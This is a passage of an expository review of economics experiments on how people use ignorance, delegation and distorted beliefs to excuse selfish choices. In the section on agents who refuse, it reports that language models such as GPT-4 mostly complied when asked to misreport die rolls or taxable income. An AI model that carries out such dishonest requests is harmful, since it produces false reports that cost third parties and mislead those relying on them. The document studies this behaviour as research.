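
Comparing each person's choices across the games gives a higher figure. Of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, 41% looked at the payoffs in both charity games. About half of these people had been generous when they could see the payoffs and were selfish when they could avoid seeing them. This group makes up 21% of those who stayed ignorant with their own money at stake, and tho Pesch and colleagues consider their behaviour plausibly strategic.

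This count could be too low because it omits selfish people who avoided the information only to feel better. It could also be too high, because some of the apparent excuse-makers may have had other reasons for avoiding the information. Of all the people who ever stayed ignorant, 16% did so only when choosing between the fair and the efficient split, where they had nothing to gain for themselves, so they evidently had a reason other than wanting an excuse. The overall rate of ignorance was also unusually low, partly because participants looked at the information more often in later sessions.

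### Ignorance that people pay for

Inattention and laziness are poor explanations for paying not to know. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) studied such payments in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*. Participants chose between $2.50 for themselves and an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to a malaria charity or nothing. They could open the envelope before choosing, which cost them up to $2, was free, or earned them up to $2.

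In the first experiment, 18% of online participants opened the envelope when doing so cost 10 cents, and 55% did when it earned them 10 cents. Among students in Karlsruhe, the share rose from 47% to 80%. In comparison games where the envelope might contain money for the participant, switching from a small reward to a small cost had much less effect. So for about a third of people, a 20-cent change was enough to overcome the wish to avoid knowing about the donation. But 45% of the online participants kept the envelope closed even when they could earn 10 cents by opening it.

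On average, the online participants gave up 40 cents to stay ignorant, while the Karlsruhe students paid 38 cents to find out. The selfish participants, who preferred $2.50 for themselves to a certain $10 donation, were the most willing to pay for ignorance. In Serra-Garcia and Szech's model, a person enjoys her $2.50 less if she knows she rejected a donation to get it. They estimate that the $2.50 then feels like about $1.80 to the online participants. The envelope contains a donation half the time, so staying ignorant is worth about 35 cents to someone who would take the money regardless. The subtraction method misses these people because it assumes that selfish people have no motive to avoid the information.

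Exley and Kessler suggest that people may pay for ignorance to save themselves time or thought. Saving time seems an unlikely reason, since Serra-Garcia and Szech found that participants who paid to remain ignorant did not finish sooner. They also found that selfish participants were willing to pay more for ignorance, 60 cents instead of 38, when told that most people thought it wrong to take the money without looking. The increase is only marginally significant (p = 0.088), but it is hard to explain by laziness and is in the direction one would expect if these participants were avoiding guilt.

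Grossman and van der Weele found a different sign that the avoidance is deliberate. Many of their participants looked up the other person's payoffs only after making their choice. Someone who was too lazy to click before choosing should not want to click afterward, when the information can no longer affect her choice.

Momsen and Ohndorf (2023), in *Information avoidance*, tried to separate motivated from unmotivated ignorance by varying which facts participants had to reveal. Participants chose between two options, each of which paid them and donated to a Red Cross Covid-19 fund. Different versions hid their own payment, the donation, both or neither. Momsen and Ohndorf found both kinds of ignorance, so they do not think inattention can explain all of it. Some of the motivated ignorance was generous, because it made giving easier. Democratic voters were more prone to this kind, and Republican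 voters to the self-serving kind.

The evidence on what increases ignorance is harder to interpret. Van der Weele (2013), in *Inconvenient Truths*, found that the cost of being fair affected how often people avoided the information, but the size of the other person's possible benefit had little effect. A higher cost gives people more reason to want an excuse, but it also means that more people would be selfish anyway and so have no use for the facts.

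### Are people who look more generous?

Vu and colleagues tested motives across the studies in their meta-analysis by comparing people who chose to learn the payoffs with people whom the experimenters told, as members of the team explain in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. Of those who were told, 55% were generous, and those who chose to learn were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous. If people failed to look only through accidents that affected everyone equally, the two groups should have been equally generous.

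These figures allow a rough estimate of who looks, assuming that looking does not itself make people more generous. About 60 in every 100 people looked, and around 37 of those 60 were generous. Since 55 in 100 are generous when told, about 18 of the 40 who stayed ignorant would have been generous too. On this estimate, about two thirds of the would-be generous people looked, compared with half of the would-be selfish ones.

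The test shows that staying ignorant is related to how much people care about the other person, but it is weaker evidence of excuse-making. Indifference alone could have produced the difference between the groups, although the Scientific American article argues otherwise. Selfish people have less use for the information and so less reason to click, which would leave a more generous group among those who looked. People who would be generous if informed, but who avoid the information, make the difference smaller, so the 7 points cannot measure how many of them there are.

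Tho Pesch and colleagues make a related criticism of the meta-analysis. Its conclusion that selfishness drives ignorance relies partly on the fact that ignorant people usually choose selfishly, but that would be a sensible choice whatever their reason for not looking. The article attributes the ignorance of all 40% to a wish "to free themselves of guilt", although it also acknowledges that some people may have failed to click unintentionally. Exley and Kessler's controls suggest that this is true of many.

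### Staying ignorant because the judgment will be lenient

A person exploits her own judgment only if she chooses a plan because a flaw in that judgment lets the plan pass. Exley and Kessler's experiments are relevant to this condition because they randomly assigned people to play for themselves or for strangers. Between 9 and 21 more people in every 100 stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, so for these people personal gain was part of the reason. The overall rate of ignorance could not establish this. A stricter count by tho Pesch and colleagues, which includes only people who also changed their behaviour, is about 5 in every 100 participants.

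However, personal gain could matter for a reason other than a lenient judgment. The control removes the need for an excuse, but it also replaces a choice between one's own money and a stranger's with a choice between two strangers, which may be less unpleasant even though somebody still loses. A decider who hates weighing her own money against a stranger's might avoid the information to escape the decision, even if she expected to judge herself accurately afterwards.

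The selfish participants who paid to keep the envelope closed are a clearer case. They would have taken the $2.50 either way, so ignorance gained them no money and spared them no hard decision. They seem to have paid for a milder judgment of the same act. Some may have wanted that judgment from the researchers, who would see their answers, rather than from themselves. Even if they wanted it from themselves, ignorance changed only how they felt about their choice. An excuse changes the behavior of people who would otherwise have been generous, and the evidence of their motive is less direct.

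These experiments also don't show that people plan their ignorance. A participant may feel slightly reluctant to click and give in to that feeling without asking herself why.

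## What happens when a selfish choice can be handed to someone else?

Delegation is better suited than the hidden-information game to finding people who search for an excuse, because it takes more deliberate effort. In the hidden-information game, a person only has to leave a button unclicked. To delegate an unpleasant decision, she has to appoint an agent, and if several are available, she can look for one who will do what she would rather not do herself.

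### Hiring an agent to do the sharing

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which one player, the principal, had money to share with a recipient over repeated rounds. Some principals decided how much to give, as in a dictator game, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing, when agents decided.

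Economists usually say people hire agents for their greater skill or lower costs, but splitting a sum of money takes no skill. Hamman and colleagues argue that principals may also delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, describe this explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible for the split and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

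A principal who hires agents repeatedly can keep one who gives the recipient little and replace one who gives more, without ever naming an amount or asking anyone to be selfish. Agents who want to be hired again then have a reason to give less. The recipient can end up with almost nothing even though the principal never decided to give so little.

Principals who decided for themselves could have kept all the money, but on average they gave more than the agents did. Wanting the most money therefore probably doesn't fully explain why principals picked agents this way. Something other than fear of retaliation held them back, and hiring an agent weakened it. It may have been their opinion of themselves, or discomfort about what the recipient would think of them. In an earlier experiment, that discomfort was enough to make some dictators give up a dollar to leave the game.

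Some of the fall in giving may also come from the agents. An agent may think his job is to look after the principal's money, not to give it away. He would then share less than the principal would have, even if she was not looking for an excuse.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, observed more directly how people choose an agent. In a supplementary study, principals saw a series of each agent's past reports, then chose a human or a machine to report die rolls for them. Higher reports earned more money. Principals preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

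The past reports gave these principals a good idea of what each agent would do, so they were not keeping themselves ignorant as they searched. If they had an excuse, it was that somebody else would tell the lie. Choosing an adviser because he holds back information would be a different kind of search, because it would leave the principal knowing less.

### Does the blame move with the decision?

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people harmed by an unfair choice blame the decider less if she delegated it. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decider, a possible delegate and two receivers. The decider could split 20 points equally, which gave everyone 5, or unfairly, which gave 9 each to herself and the delegate and 1 to each receiver. She could also pass the choice between these two splits to the delegate, who then had to make it. Each point was worth three Swiss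 francs, about $2.40 at the time.

One receiver, drawn at random, could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others. Both receivers said in advance what they would do in every possible case. The table shows the average number of points they took away.

| What happened | Taken from the decider | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Decider chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
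| Decider delegated, delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decider delegated, delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

By delegating, the decider escaped more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair split, and most of the punishment fell on the delegate. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning deciders an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

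When receivers could punish, 56% of deciders delegated, compared with 17% when they could not. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers continued to spare them from punishment.

The wish to avoid blame from others therefore explains most of the delegation in this experiment. A decider who delegates for this reason may know that she is inviting an unfair split. She profits because the receivers judge her leniently, so any flaw in judgment that she exploits is theirs rather than her own.

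The 17% (6 of 35 deciders) who delegated with no punishment to fear are harder to explain. A decider who wanted the unfair split could have chosen it herself, whereas a delegate might choose the fair one, as one of the six did. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that choosing the unfair split may be unpleasant because it conflicts with a person's intention to be fair or reveals to her that she is greedy. Letting someone else choose avoids that discomfort. The decider would then be delegating to satisfy herself, but she might also delegate because the split affects the delegate's money too and she thinks he should have a say. Most deciders did neither, and 23 of the 35 chose the unfair split themselves.

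In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegation did not make outcomes less fair when receivers could punish. Groups reached the fair split 61% of the time when deciders could delegate and 63% when they could not. The contrast with Hamman and colleagues may come from how delegates were chosen. Bartling and Fischbacher assigned them at random, so a decider could not seek out a selfish one, and only 40% of the delegates who got to choose were unfair. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including the threat of punishment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

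### What the receivers were judging

To explain whom the receivers punished, Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility. A player is responsible for an unfair split only if her move made it more likely, and her share of the responsibility is her share of the total increase in probability. Suppose that a fraction *α* of deciders choose the unfair split directly, a fraction *δ* delegate, and a fraction *β* of delegates are unfair. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is *q* = *α* + *δβ*. If the decider delegates and the delegate is unfair, then:

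- the decider's share is (*β* − *q*) / (1 − *q*), or zero if *β* is smaller than *q*
- the delegate's share is the rest.

In the experiment, *α* was 17%, *δ* was 56% and *β* was 40%, which makes *q* about 39%. Delegating therefore raised the probability of an unfair split from 39% to 40%, and the delegate's choice raised it from 40% to 100%. On this measure, the decider bears about 1% of the responsibility. The measure explains 42% of the variation in punishment, twice as much as a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was.

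This standard is generous to the decider because it compares her with the average decider, who is often unfair. A stricter judge would blame her for not guaranteeing the fair split when she could have. The receivers seem to have blamed her somewhat, since about a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from her.

Bartling and Fischbacher also let some deciders leave the choice to a die, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. Receivers then had nobody else to blame, yet they took only 2.98 points from a decider when the die gave the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when she had chosen it herself.

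### Blaming someone who had no fair option

In these games the intermediary could have chosen the fair split, so it is reasonable to blame him for not choosing it. Oexl describes an experiment, run with Zachary Grossman, in which the intermediary did not have that option. Four players shared $20, and the dictator could give everyone $5 or choose one of two unfair splits. Both unfair splits paid her and the intermediary $9 each and differed only in which of the two receivers got the remaining $2. If she delegated, the intermediary could choose only between the two unfair splits.

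A dictator who delegates in this game rules out the fair split, just as she would by choosing an unfair one herself. Even so, receivers took $1.92 from her on average, compared with $2.58 when she chose the unfair split directly. They took $1.72 from the intermediary, up from $0.95, although he could not make the outcome fair. In another version, the intermediary only pressed a button that made the computer pick one of the two splits, and his punishment did not rise significantly.

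The dictator avoided only about a quarter of her punishment here, so the receivers evidently noticed some of what she had done. Their remaining leniency is hard to defend, and Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility cannot explain it, because the intermediary did not make an unfair outcome any more likely.

*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) found the same leniency in third parties, who had lost nothing themselves. They punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer player when the transaction went through an intermediary, even a completely passive one. Coffman concludes that people judge an act by the fairness of its direct consequences rather than by its overall fairness. Oexl gives the example of the drug company Merck, which sold the rights to a cancer drug to a small firm, Ovation. Ovation then raised the price more than tenfold, and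 the public generally did not hold Merck responsible.

If people judge themselves by the same rule, using an intermediary could also ease their own conscience. The evidence for this is weak. In Oexl's experiment, delegating was the more profitable way to be selfish, but about as many dictators chose an unfair split directly as delegated. Dictators who expected delegation to save them more punishment were not significantly more likely to delegate, though Oexl collected these expectations in only half of the sessions. She suggests that handing a harmful act to somebody else may itself feel wrong. People who feel that way would think worse of themselves for delegating, so it would not give them an excuse.

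Using an intermediary doesn't always protect the decision maker from punishment either. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell receivers about the decision. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the bad news. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokesperson's style of delivery.

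### Telling a machine what to aim for

Someone who delegates a task to another person has to say what they want, or at least hint at it. People can instruct software in other ways, some of which let them leave the unpleasant part unstated. Köbis and colleagues studied whether this makes it easier to ask for cheating.

In their first study, 597 people in the United States saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and the experimenters varied how they instructed it.

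| How the participant gave the report or instruction | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | Reports that match the rolls | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | Rules that report each number as it is | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | The set with accurate reports | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The accuracy end of the dial | about 15% |

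Participants got the program to cheat more often when they had to spell out less. Köbis and colleagues had predicted this for the training examples and the dial, which they thought would let people induce cheating without saying how to do it. They had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules. Those people had to state the lie number by number, so deniability can't explain why they cheated more than people who reported for themselves. Having the program submit the false report seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

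The scoring exaggerates how steeply honesty declined. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been scored as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. But the participants weren't setting it at random, because more than a quarter of them turned it all the way to profit. Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers reported, which doesn't depend on sorting people into categories, and their main findings held.

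It is less clear whether people give vague instructions to protect their self-image or their social image. Köbis and colleagues mention that cheating can damage both, and their experiments do not separate the two. The researchers knew the rolls and could read the setting of the dial, so a participant may have preferred "maximize profit" because it looks better to a researcher than a rule to report every roll as a six. Participants' answers to questions at the end about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern.

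The person who set the dial could also easily tell what it would lead to. The only way to earn more in this task was to report false numbers, and anyone who thought briefly about "maximize profit" would have known that. With the training examples, a separate group of people mostly predicted correctly what the program would do with each set. A participant could truthfully say "I never told it to lie", but she would have found it hard to believe that it wouldn't. If she fooled herself, it was about whether asking in this way counts as lying.

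A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more of them to delegate when they could use the training examples or the dial. About half delegated whichever kind of instruction was available, and those who did cheated at about the same rates as in the first study. This is evidence against a search for excuses, because the option of giving vague instructions did not make people more likely to delegate, even though those who delegated made use of the vagueness.

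In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions to a human agent and to a machine agent in ordinary language, which left them free to be vague. The writers said they intended at least some cheating in 25% of the instructions, about the same share as when people wrote explicit rules and far less than when they used the dial. People may find it easier to use a euphemism they are given than to invent one.

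Human raters who read the instructions put the dishonest share at 40%. The writers may have played down what they were asking for, perhaps to themselves as well. But a language model classified only 26% of the same texts as dishonest, so the raters may have read too much into ambiguous wording.

Participants who wrote instructions asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. A fourth study found a small difference using a different task, in which participants reported income that was taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

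### Agents who refuse

Human agents often declined to carry out a dishonest request, even though they could earn a bonus by complying. When asked to cheat fully on the die rolls, for instance with the words "please cheat for the maximum", human agents complied 42% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions in more than 96% of cases. These figures come from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

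Köbis and colleagues also gave human agents the instructions written for machines, and machines the instructions written for humans. The gap between them remained, so it does not come from people phrasing their requests differently for machines. Three other models also complied with most requests to cheat fully on the die rolls (98% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 79% for Llama 3.3). All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

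Adding a warning to the instructions reduced cheating, but after a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the three newer models still mostly complied with requests to cheat. The most effective warning was an explicit statement that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls, and it worked best at the end of the principal's own message. Someone has to foresee the particular kind of cheating to write such a warning. A human agent may refuse to cheat without one, so a principal who wants a dishonest result without asking for it takes some risk that the agent will make her ask or will report the truth.

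## Do people bend risk, ambiguity, arithmetic and beliefs in their own favour?

People who know the facts and make the decision themselves can still find an excuse by giving those facts whatever weight suits them. Someone who would rather not donate may think that charities waste a lot of money, or that her last donation did no visible good. Such thoughts are sometimes correct, so convenience alone doesn't show that they are excuses.

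Economists address this with the same kind of comparison that separated excuses from inattention in the hidden-information game. They ask people to judge a risk, a sum or a stranger, first when no answer would help them keep money and then when one answer would. The gap between the two judgments estimates how far people are making excuses. If the first judgment doesn't capture what they honestly think, or if something besides their own gain changes between the two, the gap will partly reflect error.

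### What a 5% risk costs a charity

People usually give less when their donation is more likely to achieve nothing, which may be sensible, because a gift that might fail is worth less than one that won't. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people also exaggerate the risk when that lets them keep their money.

She recruited 100 Stanford undergraduates. Each began with a price list, a series of choices between $10 for themselves and a donation to the American Red Cross that rose from nothing to $30 in $2 steps. The row where a student switched to the donation determined *X*, the donation that student valued as much as $10 for themselves. The average *X* was $17.30 among the 57 students in the main analysis.

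The students then valued a series of lotteries. Some paid $10 to the student and others paid $*X* to the Red Cross, with a probability between 5% and 95%, and otherwise paid nothing. The students valued each lottery twice, once against guaranteed money for themselves and once against guaranteed money for the Red Cross.

For example, a student whose *X* is $20 sees a list that offers a choice between a 95% chance of $20 for the Red Cross and a certain donation to it, which rises to $20 in one-dollar steps. If she prefers the lottery to a certain $18 but prefers a certain $19 to the lottery, Exley takes the midpoint and values the lottery at $18.50. This is 92.5% of $20, so the risk lowers the lottery's value by 7.5%. The student gets nothing from this list whatever she chooses, so she has no reason to exaggerate her dislike of the risk.

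Another list offers the same lottery for the charity against certain money for herself, rising to $10 in 50-cent steps. She has already shown that $20 for the Red Cross is worth $10 to her. If a 5% risk lowers that value by 7.5%, the lottery should be worth about $9.25 to her, and she should choose it until the list offers her $9.50. Instead she chooses the lottery over $6.50 but takes the $7. This puts its value at $6.75, or 67.5% of $10, so the same 5% risk has lowered the value by about a third.

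This student is invented, but her answers are close to the averages in Exley's study. At a 5% risk, participants discounted the charity's lottery by 8% when the alternative was a certain donation and by 32% when it was money for themselves.

The next table averages over all seven probabilities Exley used, whose mean is 50%. The values are percentages of what the prize would be worth if it were certain.

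| Lottery pays | Certain alternative pays | Average value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 51.8% |
| Red Cross | Red Cross | 51.9% |
| Student | Red Cross | 57.1% |
| Red Cross | Student | 42.1% |

People treated the two lotteries alike until their own money competed with the charity's. Then they gave more weight to the charity's risk and less to their own, and a gap of about 15 percentage points opened between the two lotteries. A single attitude to risk can't explain this, because it would make all four values the same. Greater caution with a charity's money can't explain it either, because the Red Cross's lottery would then get a low value whatever people compared it with.

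Many students also contradicted themselves. With a 95% chance of winning, 72% valued the Red Cross's lottery below their own when they priced both in money for themselves, but 63% valued it at least as highly as their own when they priced both in donations. Exley calculates that 42% did both, so their ranking of the lotteries depended on how they priced them. Some of these reversals may be slight, because they include students who gave the two lotteries equal prices in donations. But a person who is consistently cautious about risk has no reason to reverse her preference, even slightly.

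Students might have distrusted the experimenter to run the charity's lottery fairly, or the Red Cross to spend the money well. Exley argues that such distrust can't explain why they became more relaxed about risk to their own $10 when the alternative was a donation. In a second study, she replaced the Red Cross with another student and found a gap of about 22 points among the 29 people she could analyse.

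Errors in *X*, which Exley measured only once, are harder to rule out. If a student appeared more generous on that first list than she really is, her *X* is too low, and she will look like an excuse-maker on every later list that sets her money against the charity's, even if she treats risk the same way throughout. Exley guarded against this by rounding *X* up. But she left out the 42 students who would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation, since she could not find their *X*. A student who belonged in that group but picked a donation by mistake stayed in the sample with an *X* that was too low, while one who made the opposite mistake dropped out. When Exley put the 42 back and set their *X* at $30, the gap rose to 47 points. She suggests that more selfish people may make more excuses, but an *X* that is too low would produce the same rise.

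### Two attempts to repeat the result

The graduate class in Pittsburgh that repeated the hidden-information game also repeated Exley's experiment. Ahumada and colleagues found the same pattern among 56 usable participants, but the gap was 6.8 points instead of 15.1, with a p-value of 0.081.

The part of the effect that concerns the charity's risk fell by about half, from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and remained statistically significant (p = 0.031). The part that concerns the participant's own risk fell from 5.3 to 2.1 points, and what remains could easily be due to chance. This second part matters because Exley relied on it to answer the worry about distrust.

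The Pittsburgh team replaced the Red Cross with the children's hospital as the charity and had experimenters read out an appeal on its behalf, which may have made the donation harder to dismiss. Participants marked a single switching point on each of 17 lists instead of making 600 separate choices. The team chose a sample size that gave a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so an effect half that size could easily miss significance.

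Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, tested 200 people near Lyon and analysed data from 178 of them. Participants first picked their favourite of three well-known French charities. In the risky lotteries, the chance of winning was always 50%.

Participants valued a lottery for themselves at 47% of its prize when the alternative was certain money for themselves, and at 75% when the alternative was a donation, a gap of 28 points in the selfish direction. For lotteries that paid the charity, the gap was 9 points. But 71 participants would not give up €10 even for a €30 donation, so their *X* was too low. When Garcia and colleagues excluded them, the gap for participants' own lotteries was still about 17 points, while the gap for the charity's lotteries shrank to 2.6 points and was no longer significant. Garcia and colleagues regard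 this as a very conservative test, since the least generous people may be the most inclined to make excuses.

The two replications therefore support different halves of the original finding. In Pittsburgh, people exaggerated the charity's risk but did not clearly play down their own. In Lyon, they played down their own risk but did not clearly exaggerate the charity's. Every estimate points in the self-serving direction, which would be unlikely if there were no effect. But the size of the effect and the kind of risk it applies to are much less certain than Exley's original figures suggest.

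### When nobody knows the odds

A donor rarely knows the exact chance that her money will do good. Economists call a situation ambiguous when people don't know the odds, and risky when they do. Most people would rather bet on known odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity might also make excuses easier, because a person who has to guess the odds can guess whatever suits her.

Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, gave dictators a choice between a fairly equal split and an unfair one, which was less generous and made the other person's payment depend on a lottery. Dictators chose the unfair split more often when the lottery's odds were ambiguous than when they were known. Ambiguity aversion would lead to the opposite result, since a dictator who dislikes unknown odds and assumes the other person does too should be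 more reluctant to impose them.

An earlier version of the work, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), describes the beliefs behind these choices. Dictators estimated that the ambiguous lottery was worth more to the other person than a comparable lottery with known odds, even when the experimenters paid them for accurate estimates. But when dictators were first held to the unfavourable view of ambiguity that they took with nothing at stake, both the inflated estimates and the extra unfairness disappeared. It seems that people could hold the convenient view only as long as nothing reminded them of their usual one.

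Garcia and colleagues object that the dictators were estimating the effects of choices they had already made. The dictators may have judged an unfair choice favourably after making it, instead of bending their judgment in order to make it.

To avoid that problem, Garcia and colleagues used Exley's price lists, which rely on choices alone. In some lotteries, participants knew only that the chance of winning was between 25% and 75%, and in others they knew nothing about it. The researchers expected more excuses under ambiguity than under risk but did not find them. Under ambiguity, the gap was 30 points for participants' own lotteries and 7 points for the charity's, compared with 28 and 9 under risk. It made no difference whether the odds were partly or wholly unknown. People gave less under ambiguity, but apparently because they dislike ambiguity in general.

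The two experiments may not conflict, because different beliefs were convenient in each. Haisley and Weber's dictators wanted to impose a lottery on somebody, so optimism about its odds suited them, while the donors in Lyon wanted a reason not to give, which made pessimism about the charity's odds convenient. Most people are already pessimistic about unknown odds, which may have left the donors little room to become more so. Whatever the explanation, vagueness alone doesn't seem to create excuses.

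### A low opinion of the other person

A person can also justify taking someone's money by deciding that the other person deserves to lose it. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2015) tested this in a game that Ahumada and colleagues later repeated. Two players start with 10 tokens each, and one of them, the allocator, can move tokens between the two accounts. The experimenters randomly let some allocators move up to two tokens and others up to eight.

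Meanwhile the partner decides whether to accept a side payment. If he refuses, every token is worth $1.50. If he accepts, he gets an extra $5, but every token is worth only 50 cents. If nobody moves tokens, accepting reduces the partner's earnings from $15 to $10 and the allocator's from $15 to $5. If the allocator takes eight tokens, accepting raises the partner's earnings from $3 to $6. The experimenters call acceptance corrupt, and an allocator who expects it may feel entitled to take tokens.

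The partner decides without knowing how many tokens the allocator can take, so that number gives no information about whether he is corrupt and should not, on average, affect the allocator's opinion of him. But in the original experiment, allocators who could take eight tokens were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner was corrupt than those who could take two. Their estimate of how common corruption was among all the partners in the session was also 15 points higher.

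The Pittsburgh team found a difference of 22.5 points for beliefs about the partner (p = 0.056) and a difference of only 3 points, which could be due to chance, for beliefs about the session.

Ahumada and colleagues had changed the instructions, which may explain the second result. Their version stated plainly that partners did not know what allocators could do, whereas the original left participants to work this out. An allocator who missed the point could honestly expect a partner facing the loss of eight tokens to take the side payment in self-defence. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from misunderstanding. In support, Ahumada and colleagues mention that another team, which kept the original instructions, found the gap in both beliefs.

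They also suggest that allocators may bend their beliefs only as far as they need to. An allocator can justify taking from one person by thinking badly of just that person, which would explain why the session-wide belief did not change. The unchanged belief also counts against another innocent explanation, that someone who has just taken eight tokens might conclude from her own conduct that people are greedy, because she should then think worse of everybody.

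A convenient belief can also be true. In the original experiment 66% of partners took the side payment, so an allocator's suspicion of her partner was correct about two times in three. In Pittsburgh, 26% took it. Because the experiment detects excuses only by comparing groups, it can't identify which suspicious allocators would have thought better of their partners if they had had less to gain themselves.

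### Mistakes in simple sums

Exley and Kessler (2024) report in *Motivated Errors* that people make self-serving mistakes even in simple addition, where the answer can be checked. Beliefs about strangers are easier to distort because nobody can check them at the time.

When a donation appears as several amounts to add up instead of a total, someone who is slightly confused may underestimate it and keep her own money. If the confusion is honest, she should make the same mistake when her own money isn't involved. Exley and Kessler found that people made addition errors that could help justify a selfish choice, but stopped making them when the experimenters removed the selfish motive.

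*Motivated Errors* reports three sets of experiments, with 5,432 participants according to one summary. Besides addition, the experiments covered two familiar biases that arise in harder problems. These were correlation neglect, which means treating pieces of information as independent when they partly repeat each other, and anchoring, which means letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Selfish motives made people more prone to these biases in some cases and less prone in others, as one would expect if people rely on a bias when it helps them and recognise it when it doesn't.

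The effect of sums on giving may come from their difficulty rather than from excuse-seeking. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, had participants choose between taking and giving money, and replaced the amounts with sums for some of them. Those who had to calculate responded less to changes in the payments. In Witzig's model, the extra difficulty can by itself push choices in a particular direction, because people who are unsure of the amounts rely less on them. A donor faced with a hard sum might then fall back on her usual answer, which may be to keep the money.

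Exley and Kessler's comparison with choices that involve no selfish motive answers part of this, but perhaps not all. People may have a habit of keeping their own money but not other people's, so difficulty would affect the two kinds of choice differently. The cases where self-interest *reduced* a bias are harder to explain by difficulty, since difficulty alone gives people no reason to think more clearly.

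In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) exactly reproduced every result in the original paper from its data and code. They could not thoroughly check whether the results hold under other methods of analysis, because essential data on individual participants were missing. The reproduction shows that the paper's calculations are correct, but not whether new participants would behave the same way.

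Exley and Kessler describe their participants as *acting* confused, and someone might act confused in front of researchers while knowing what the donation is worth.

### Is there an excuse-seeking type of person?

If some people habitually look for excuses that satisfy their own moral judgment, they should find one in each of these experiments. Someone who exaggerates a charity's risk should also tend to leave payoffs hidden and to be suspicious of a partner whose money they could take.

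Exley thought she had found such people. At the end of her experiment, students also played the hidden-information game. She called them wigglers if they chose the fair option when they could see the conflicting table but took the larger payment without looking when it was hidden. About a quarter of her main sample, roughly 14 people, were wigglers. Their valuations of the two lotteries differed by about 22 points when their own money competed with the charity's, compared with 9 points for students who were generous in both versions of the game.

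She also found that students who exaggerated the charity's risk tended to play down their own. This is weaker evidence of a type of person than it seems, because both measurements depend on the same *X*, so a student whose *X* was too low would appear to do both.

Every Pittsburgh participant did either the risk task or the belief task and then played the hidden-information game, which made it possible to test for a link across all three kinds of excuse. Ahumada and colleagues sorted people in each task into those who were selfish without an excuse, those who were selfish only with one, and those who were generous throughout. The table shows the correlation between belonging to a group in the first task and belonging to the same group in the hidden-information game. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

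| Task compared with the hidden-information game | Excuse-seekers | Openly selfish people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, Exley's original data | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| Risk, Pittsburgh | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Beliefs about a partner, Pittsburgh | −0.31 | −0.07 |

Selfishness carried over between the risk task and the hidden-information game, but excuse-seeking didn't. Sorting people this way shows no link in Exley's own data either, so her evidence for an excuse-seeking type depends on how the data are analysed. The Pittsburgh team also found no link when they repeated her analysis on their own participants.

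These samples can't exclude a modest connection. With about 100 people in Exley's data and 66 in the Pittsburgh risk task, the true correlation could be as high as 0.2 or 0.3. A strong connection looks unlikely. Poor measurement might hide one, as Ahumada and colleagues acknowledge, since each task sorts people on the basis of a few choices, but those choices were enough to identify selfish people in the risk task. In the belief task, which had only 35 people, nothing carried over, so we can learn little from that comparison.

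Ahumada and colleagues also caution that people may limit how many excuses they make. A participant who has just thought badly of a partner in order to take his tokens may feel that she can't get away with another excuse in the next game, particularly with the same experimenter watching. Or she may compensate by behaving better. Psychologists have a related idea, called moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel freer to do a bad one. If so, even someone who habitually makes excuses will rarely make two in a single session. The negative correlation in the belief task fits this explanation, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.074), and Ahumada and colleagues could not test the idea.

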